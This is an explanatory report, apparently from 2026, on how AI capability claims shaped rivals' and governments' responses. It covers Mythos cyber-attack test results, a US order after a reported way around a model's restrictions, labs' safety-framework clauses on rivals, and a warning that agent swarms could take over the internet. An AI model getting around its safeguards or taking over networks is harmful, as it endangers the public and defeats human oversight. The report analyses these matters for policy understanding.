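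About three weeks after the announcement, the institute published results for OpenAI's new model, GPT‑5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that GPT‑5.5 completed the simulated attack twice in ten attempts, compared with three times for Mythos, and did better than Mythos on a range of puzzles. Anthropic had estimated that rivals would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities.

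However, the institute had tested an early version of Mythos. Anthropic later gave it a newer version, and the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported much better results. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts, including on a second simulated network that no model had taken over before.

| Model | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
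| Mythos, earlier version | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos, newer version | 6 | 3 |
| GPT‑5.5 | 2, later 3 | 0 |

People comparing "Mythos" with GPT‑5.5 could therefore draw different conclusions from accurate figures, depending on which version they meant. Ten attempts is also a small sample. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, chance alone would split the successes six to three or more unevenly about 37 per cent of the time.

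Near-perfect scores added to the confusion. Mythos succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in one of the institute's test sets. GPT‑5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after the institute removed a limit on computing. The tasks were too easy to show whether the models were equally capable or whether Mythos was extraordinarily skilled, though a sceptic could cite the scores as proof of the first and an admirer of Mythos as proof of the second.

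In June, the research organisation Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into a single scale and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval of three to 13 months). It had reached in April a level that the trend predicted for November. GPT‑5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of one to five months).

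This is good evidence that Mythos was a real advance in exploitation, though it is not wholly independent of Anthropic. Epoch AI attributes much of the improvement to large gains on four sets of tests. Anthropic created one of these and supported the development of two others, and the fourth was the British institute's pair of simulated networks. By the central estimates, GPT‑5.5 was only about four months of progress behind Mythos, so Anthropic had overestimated how long its lead would last.

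The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is much less clear, because no suitable benchmark was hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI looked instead at 21 organisations, including some of Anthropic's partners. They published 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. But the partners had also received a large amount of free computing to search with, and a company that spends five times as much on looking for flaws will find more of them even with an old model. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called it "just not true" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Epoch AI thought that Mythos's main advantages in discovery were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws to repair first.

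The two sides were also partly arguing about different abilities. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic was most concerned in internal testing by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. But the company's announcement had emphasized the number of flaws Mythos had found. Critics reasonably tested the claim about finding flaws, for which Anthropic's case was weaker.

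### From a bank meeting to an executive order

American officials acted before any of these results appeared. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting. White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the warning on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Anthropic had been discussing the model with the government, so Bessent and Powell probably knew about it before the public did.

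On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements allowing the government to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Mythos may have hastened the agreements, but the testing programme already existed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had first signed similar agreements in 2024.

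A larger change was under way in the White House. On his first day back in office, President Trump had revoked an order that asked developers to carry out safety evaluations. Fifteen months later, his staff were considering giving the government a formal role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* called Mythos the first model to trigger panic, but added that GPT‑5.5 now matched it and that Chinese developers were racing to catch up. So officials would soon have faced the same problem even without Anthropic's announcement, which most likely brought their response forward by weeks or months.

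An early draft of an executive order called on developers to give the government access to certain models up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In May Trump cancelled publication of a stricter version than the one he eventually signed, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, then secured a shorter testing period and helped keep the arrangement voluntary.

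Trump signed the narrower order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It told officials to develop classified tests of models' skill in cyberattacks. Developers of the most capable models could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. It also told agencies to strengthen their own defences and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

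The warning about Claude Mythos Preview made the government more willing to examine models before release, but fear of losing the AI race limited how far it would go. Anthropic had encouraged both responses in its announcement, where it asked governments to help assess the risks of AI and argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in the technology.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

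In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. Within three weeks it released Mythos 5, a modestly stronger successor, and Fable 5, a public version with restrictions on searching for vulnerabilities.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, wrote in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the department apparently acted because another company had told it about a possible way around the models' restrictions. The center also pointed out that the government had not had time to set up the classified tests Trump had ordered ten days earlier.

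The gap in Anthropic's safeguards reported in June best explains why officials issued this order when they did. They had believed for two months that Anthropic's models were dangerous but had not imposed export controls. Anthropic's April claim that its technology was powerful contributed only indirectly, because a gap in the safeguards would hardly have mattered if officials had thought the model was ordinary.

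Politics may also have influenced the June order. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. The Brennan Center reports suspicions that the order was connected to this dispute, but allies of the administration denied any connection.

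The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June but kept the right to restrict the models again. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. These are, at least on paper, changes in safety practice, and they resulted from pressure over the reported gap.

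### Whether rivals sped up

In Ding's model, a true warning like Anthropic's can make a competitor hurry. OpenAI is the competitor most likely to have responded this way. It did expand Trusted Access, a programme that gives approved security workers less restricted versions of its models, and helped government agencies and allied countries to join. But the programme already existed before the Mythos announcement.

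Soon after the announcement, OpenAI introduced a specialised model, GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, which it also withheld from the general public. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* presents this as an attempt not to be outdone. That may be right, but a company can quickly adapt an existing model and announce it without speeding up its main research.

GPT‑5.5 is also poor evidence that Anthropic's announcement drove competitors to try to catch up. It was ready for the British institute to test within weeks of the announcement, so OpenAI must have begun developing it earlier. OpenAI may have brought the release forward by a few days or shortened its final safety tests, but public records do not show either. The clearest recorded change to its schedule was a delay. In June, the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT‑5.6, to approved partners. OpenAI complied and postponed the full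 public launch, although Altman complained that the process was not "optimal".

Google and Microsoft had less need to guess what Mythos could do, since they could use it themselves. The claim may have changed their private plans, but its clearest effects on spending were in cyber defence. Anthropic paid for much of the partners' search for software flaws, and some partners repaired flaws much faster than before. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times its usual number of repairs into one release.

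Newport advised people to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent had verified them. Anyone who followed that advice in April would have missed a real advance in exploitation and waited until June for a reasonable estimate of its size. But accepting the whole announcement would have meant overestimating how long Anthropic would stay ahead and how clearly Mythos's success at finding flaws proved a leap. Bessent and Powell did not need to decide how much of the announcement to believe before they warned the banks, because checking a bank's defences would have been worthwhile even if Mythos had turned out to be no better than its rivals. Speeding up a competing model or relaxing its safety tests would have been much harder to justify on an unverified claim.

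## How AI companies respond to what rivals seem to have

### What the Navier–Stokes rumour cost

In September 2026, OpenAI sped up its work in response to an unverified claim, the rumour about the Millennium Prize problems. It gave separate groups of AI agents different versions of each open problem, so that some looked for a proof and others for a disproof. It also gave them some easier problems, including the Euler problem, which asks whether the motion of a fluid without viscosity can break down, with speeds growing without limit. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours.

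That success led OpenAI to focus on Navier–Stokes, the same question for fluids with viscosity. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents running at once. They finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

Across all the problems, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, including about 130 billion for Navier–Stokes. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT‑6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, which fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives mentioned. This is a lot to spend on a mathematics problem but very little for a leading AI company. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in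 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Anthropic was paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing, which works out to $15 million every nine hours.

The rumour was wrong about both what the breakthrough was and who had made it. According to Axios, Sam Altman said OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too." But Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster had worked together privately, and Anthropic had no formal role. Buckmaster wrote that they had used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's Claude, so OpenAI was trying to match a result that its own models had helped produce.

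OpenAI had a chance to check the rumour while its agents were still working. On 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that the work was not an Anthropic project and that there was much confusion about which problem the pair had solved. The mathematician replied that details would help "to avoid competing here". Buckmaster, who had not yet published, offered to talk the following week, and OpenAI had its proof two days later. More detail might not have stopped the effort, because the agents' success on the Euler problem soon gave OpenAI a better reason to continue than the rumour.

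Buckmaster and Alpöge also rushed. They had verified their Euler result in Lean on 22 August and wanted to spend weeks making the proof readable, but they published early because of what Buckmaster called outside pressure. He apologised for the write-up, which he called "AI slop". The rush made the proof harder to read but no less reliable, since Lean had already checked it.

The two sides still disagree about credit. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had adopted the pair's approach after hearing about it, and whether their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had helped train the model. OpenAI denies using their work, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had improved its models. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the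 pair's, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the company's Euler proof was completely different.

### Google after ChatGPT, and OpenAI after Gemini 3

Companies have changed their plans more when a rival released a product that anyone could try. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it widely, partly because executives feared that its mistakes would damage the company's reputation. Within three weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved people from research, safety and other departments to work on AI products. He later said that he had not issued a code red himself, though others might have used the phrase in emails.

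In January 2023 Google was reportedly planning to present more than 20 new products that year and speed up their fairness and ethics reviews. It also intended to "recalibrate" the amount of risk it would accept. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg then reported that Google's own reviewers had judged that Bard wasn't ready, and that Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance work, had overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

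On either account, ChatGPT led Google to rush out a product that Google's reviewers had warned about. This is stronger evidence of a rival affecting safety decisions than anything in the Navier–Stokes case. Google judged ChatGPT's capabilities correctly but may have overestimated the immediate danger to its business. Its search advertising revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $175 billion in 2023.

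Three years later, OpenAI was the one responding to a rival. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it took first place on several leaderboards. About two weeks later, Altman told employees in a memo that OpenAI was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT. According to news reports of the memo, he was delaying work on advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and Pulse, a feature that prepares a personal daily briefing. He also encouraged employees to transfer temporarily to the ChatGPT team.

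OpenAI released GPT‑5.2 on 11 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the company had been working on the model for many months and the code red was not why it was released that week. A new model takes longer than three weeks to build, so the alarm can have affected only the last stage. The delays to other projects are better evidence of its effect, though at least one delay was short, because OpenAI announced in January that it would start testing advertisements.

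Altman said on the day of the release that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's business less than the company had feared. Like Google in 2022, OpenAI seems to have judged its rival's technology fairly well but overestimated how many customers it would lose. Both companies were reacting to good products that threatened their income, and they would have had reason to respond even if their rivals had made no capability claims.

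### OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards

Three leading developers state in their safety frameworks that a rival's actions can affect their own precautions. OpenAI added such a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, for example by helping people make biological weapons, and one with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat. If another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that capability.

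Before OpenAI relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival, it must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. Relaxing them must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

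OpenAI's reason is that its precautions prevent less harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose a model without safeguards would enable ten attacks a year, and OpenAI's safeguards would stop nine of them. If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the attackers can use that one, and OpenAI's safeguards may stop hardly any attacks, though they would still cost as much and inconvenience honest users.

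Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Critics worry that one careless company could lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI must keep its own standard above its rival's, which limits this danger, but only if OpenAI judges the rival correctly.

Suppose two companies both follow the rule, and their safeguards score 90 and 80 on a scale of 100. If the first company mistakenly scores its rival at 50, it can drop to 55 and still believe it is the safer of the two. The rival, at 80, can now correctly confirm that a competitor has weaker safeguards, and may drop to 60. One mistake has lowered the first company's score by 35 points and the second's by 20. With accurate estimates, the first company could have dropped only to just above 80, and the second could not have lowered its safeguards at all.

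Mistakes of this kind are plausible because companies keep many details of their safeguards secret. The framework refers to "public evidence" of the safeguards on other companies' models, but a company that says nothing about its safeguards may have none, or may not want to help people get around them. The requirement for rigorous confirmation should keep OpenAI from assuming that a silent company has no safeguards, if OpenAI's leaders take the requirement seriously. OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the clause's conditions do not apply to those judgments.

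*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from the time, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI still uses it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cyberattacks, which under the framework calls for extra safeguards even during development. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any reduction in safeguards because of a rival.

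### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had promised in the original version of its policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

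Anthropic promised to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic does not yet match their precautions.

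These promises do not cover the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and none is sure how careful the others are. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless, while Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it can establish that its rivals are far behind or very careful. A competitor that hinted at a powerful internal model could release Anthropic from its promise to delay even if the model did not exist, because Anthropic would no longer have clear evidence of a lead.

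Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, they also need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. When Anthropic uses this argument to go ahead despite high risk across the industry, it must describe in a risk report what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards. It publishes these reports but can remove sensitive parts.

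Anthropic's main reason for changing its safety pledge was that if a careful company stopped alone, it would fall behind and the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed weak regulation, and described the new version as weakening one of the company's cornerstone safety pledges.

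The critics have a good point about timing. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that point approached. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that its latest model did not cross an important threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Its own progress might soon have subjected it to demanding requirements, regardless of what its rivals had.

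Anthropic also did not identify a particular rival that had forced it to change its safety commitment. The policy describes the danger of careless developers setting the pace and adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic made the change because of what it expected competitors to do, so it was responding to a capability estimate, but there is no sign that the estimate came from anyone's exaggeration.

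### Google DeepMind's marginal risk

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do when one of its own models could help people cause serious harm. It also considers how well its safeguards work and how widely it plans to release the model. The company reasons that if the other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

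It can also accept less protection against theft of a model's weights than it normally recommends, for example if its protection already matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. It argues that strong security has limited social value unless the whole field adopts it, because a thief who wants a dangerous model will steal the least protected one.

A boast about an internal model could matter under OpenAI's clause, which also covers models that a rival has developed but not released, but it should not affect the comparison with other public models. Google DeepMind's staff can test a public model and try to get around its safeguards, though it is much harder for them to find out how well another company protects its weights.

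Google DeepMind's framework has fewer formal limits. It doesn't require the company to announce that a rival's weak safeguards influenced a release, or to stay more protective than that rival. An "appropriate governance function" inside the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, praised several changes but criticised the framework's thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement.

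| Developer | Who decides | Evidence about rivals | What can change | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by an internal committee | Rigorous confirmation of a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Safeguards for that capability | Safeguards stay |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and policy officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all rivals are careful | Whether Anthropic must delay | No duty to delay |
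| Google DeepMind | Internal governance function | Capabilities and safeguards of other models | Whether a release is acceptable, and the level of security | Left to judgement |

### The calls to slow down

Companies that speed up because of one another might also slow down together. On 12 September 2026, four days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

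Amodei's rivals agreed within hours. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

OpenAI had already written, in its announcement of the Navier–Stokes proof, that its goals might require "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress", so Altman was not simply following Amodei. Public pressure was growing too. A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

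The executives promised very little that anyone could check. Amodei asked for independent auditors to examine the companies' safety standards and for countries to cooperate on rules. Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. Agreeing that the industry should slow down does not commit a company to limiting its own next model, and Musk's three words included no commitment from xAI.

Some observers thought the calls were a commercial strategy. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. A Chinese analyst told Global Times that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary technical lead into a permanent barrier. Audits and safety tests that cost a large company a small share of its income could ruin a small company. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026)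 pointed out that the big American developers were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding their advantage.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of its plans. One analyst suggested that talk of responsible restraint could make slower revenue growth look like a virtue. A warning that AI may soon be able to take over the internet is also a capability claim, and investors may find it attractive. Altman had made a similar complaint in April about Anthropic's "fear-based marketing". But Amodei had been warning about AI for years before Anthropic had any shares to sell, and a promise to develop products more slowly could easily have put investors off.

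Global Times has a motive to discredit the calls, because Amodei wanted to keep restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. Some of its evidence is weak. It cites GPT‑6 Astra as a sign that OpenAI is insincere, but OpenAI released that model before Amodei published his essay. It also lists Anthropic's enormous contracts for computing power, but a company needs computers to serve existing customers as well as to train new models. Its best evidence is a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work.

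A company that wanted to hold back its competitors would call for a general slowdown and carry on in the meantime. So would a company that sincerely believed, as Anthropic wrote in its safety policy, that stopping alone would leave less careful developers in front. To show that it was sincere, Anthropic would have to do something that a purely commercial company would avoid, such as letting outsiders measure the progress of its internal models and accepting a limit if its main rivals did the same.

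Anthropic's later statements do not suggest that it had slowed down by November. In a securities filing on November 10, it said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. One way to meet that threshold is to observe or expect AI progress at twice its earlier rate, largely because AI is doing the research. Nine days later, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record.

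Meeting the threshold made Anthropic's promises about competitors relevant. But OpenAI and Google were working on models of similar strength, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, and its promise to delay as the leader probably did not apply. Amodei could still have chosen to slow Anthropic down, but the company's policy would have required it only if its rivals had looked much weaker or much more careful.

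## Claims about China's progress and American policy

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. He said democratic countries should slow down only as far as they could while keeping American companies ahead, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. How much time that leaves for safety work depends on the size of the lead. If Chinese developers keep up their pace, a six-month pause would leave American companies ahead if their lead is eight months, but behind if it is two.

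### Estimates from years to nanoseconds

Well-placed people have given very different estimates of the lead.

| Date | Speaker | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | United States two to three years ahead |
| January 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | DeepSeek's V3 close to American models seven to ten months older |
| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House adviser | China three to six months behind |
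| November 2025 | Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia | China "nanoseconds behind" |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | China a matter of months behind |
| September 2026 | President Trump | United States "leading China in AI" |

Some of the change reflects real Chinese progress, but several speakers also had something to gain. Huang wanted to sell more chips in China, and a tiny American lead suggested that export controls had failed. Amodei gave his estimate in an essay that argued for stricter controls.

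The estimates diverged again after Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone", partly because K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of building web pages. Analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks. The newsletter Interconnects suggested three to five months, and thezvi's *On Kimi K3* put the gap at four months or more, most likely six.

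### The gap on tests

A gap given in months usually means how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The choice of tests can change the estimate fourfold. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and the scores in its own report put the model level with American models about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), ran nine tests and found the model closer to OpenAI's GPT‑5, which was eight months old.

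DeepSeek's V4 nearly matched the newer GPT‑5.5 in competition mathematics, where both scored close to 100 per cent. It did much worse on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language (44 per cent against 78) and on a set of abstract puzzles (46 against 79). CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls on China, and outsiders cannot repeat the private tests. CAISI did reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores, which makes a faulty test set-up less likely.

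In July, CAISI (2026) assessed GLM‑5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated Kimi K3's gap with the US frontier on two indexes that combine many tests.

| Chinese model | Basis of comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek chose | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | 8 |
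| GLM‑5.2 | CAISI's tests, overall | 6 |
| GLM‑5.2 | CAISI's tests, cyber only | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index (preliminary) | About 5 |

Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, so models that are good at everyday office and programming work score well on it. Epoch AI's index accounts for each test's difficulty, so models get more credit for solving problems that few models can solve. Kimi K3 was strong at everyday work and weaker at these harder problems.

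The difference was clearest in cyberattacks. A week after the Axios headline, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 was "significantly below" the best American models. When given 41 flaws in a browser component, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. In the 32-step simulated attack that UK AISI had used to test Mythos, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps, so K3 was roughly five months behind American models on this test.

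Gaps given as percentages are even harder to compare than gaps given in months. Stanford University's annual AI report found that the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's figures as 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of around 3 per cent the lowest on record. These figures come from different scoring systems, so the difference between 2.7 and 9 per cent does not mean that the lead tripled between March and May.

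On many such scales, a percentage difference between scores has little meaning. CAISI gave GPT‑5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 a score of 800, which is 37 per cent lower. If CAISI had added 1,000 points to every score, the difference would have been only 20 per cent, though neither model would have changed. The difference in points is more informative. Every 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a gap of 460 points means about 14 times the odds. On a task where V4 has an even chance, GPT‑5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

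Longer records show that the American lead has shrunk but not disappeared. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The British institute estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten in early 2025, The Decoder reported.

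These comparisons mostly measure past gaps between released models. Amodei's proposal depends more on how long China will need to match today's best American models, including those that companies are withholding. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match the general ability of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That lag is about twice the gap found in the backward-looking comparisons.

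### Chips, cost, energy and adoption

A country can be behind on the best model and ahead on something else. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes this point in its title, and its summary attributes the variety of races partly to constraints on Chinese industry.

| Measure | Evidence | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Chinese models mostly four to eight months behind in 2026 | United States |
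| Advanced chips | Chinese developers have relied on Nvidia chips, which export controls restrict | United States |
| Cost of use | DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests | China, among models of similar ability |
| New electricity capacity | 429 gigawatts in China in 2024, 51 in the United States | China |
| Free models in use | Many American companies build on Chinese open-weight models | China |
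| Private investment | $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 | United States |

The investment figure comes from Caixin Global's (2026) summary of the Stanford report, which also puts China ahead in research publications and robots.

The cost comparison between Chinese and American models can change quickly. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on both cost and performance. By the following spring, DeepSeek's V4 ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive than GPT‑5.4 mini, depending on the test. Those two models have similar ability, and a lower cost doesn't help a customer whose task only the best model can do.

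People who want export controls can point to chips, where the United States has a lead over China to protect, while those who want more power stations can point to electricity, where it is behind.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The most influential Chinese capability claim so far was about cost. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published in late December 2024, DeepSeek estimated that training the model cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

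DeepSeek's report stated that its published cost figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and priced the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour. At $30,000 each, buying the 2,048 chips in the cluster DeepSeek used would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure, though the company could use them again for other models.

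The narrow claim was probably accurate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that a model of this size, trained on this much text, should need about 2.5 million chip hours, close to what DeepSeek had reported. DeepSeek had built an efficient model, but the computing it needed still followed the usual relationship with size and data.

Few people outside the field noticed the figure until DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. News reports then often gave $5.6 million, or "under $6 million", as the cost of R1 or even of catching up with OpenAI. They compared it with the more than $100 million that Sam Altman had said GPT‑4 cost. But R1 was built on top of V3, and DeepSeek did not publish the $294,000 cost of that extra training until September. Amodei offered a fairer comparison at the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which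 he said had cost Anthropic a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek's model was cheaper, but by much less than the headlines implied, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling every year.

DeepSeek had disclosed the main limits of its number. The exaggeration came from other people, who repeated the number without those limits.

On Monday 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". The comparison fits in a way Schumer may not have intended, because R1, like the satellite, proved what a rival's engineers could do but left the scale of the effort unknown. The price of one training run did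 not show how much DeepSeek had spent to get there.

### What companies and Washington did next

Altman called DeepSeek's R1 impressive and promised to "pull up some releases". Four days after the market fell, OpenAI released o3‑mini, a smaller reasoning model, and let people use it for free. OpenAI had announced in December that it planned to release o3‑mini around the end of January, so DeepSeek more likely affected the price and publicity than the release date.

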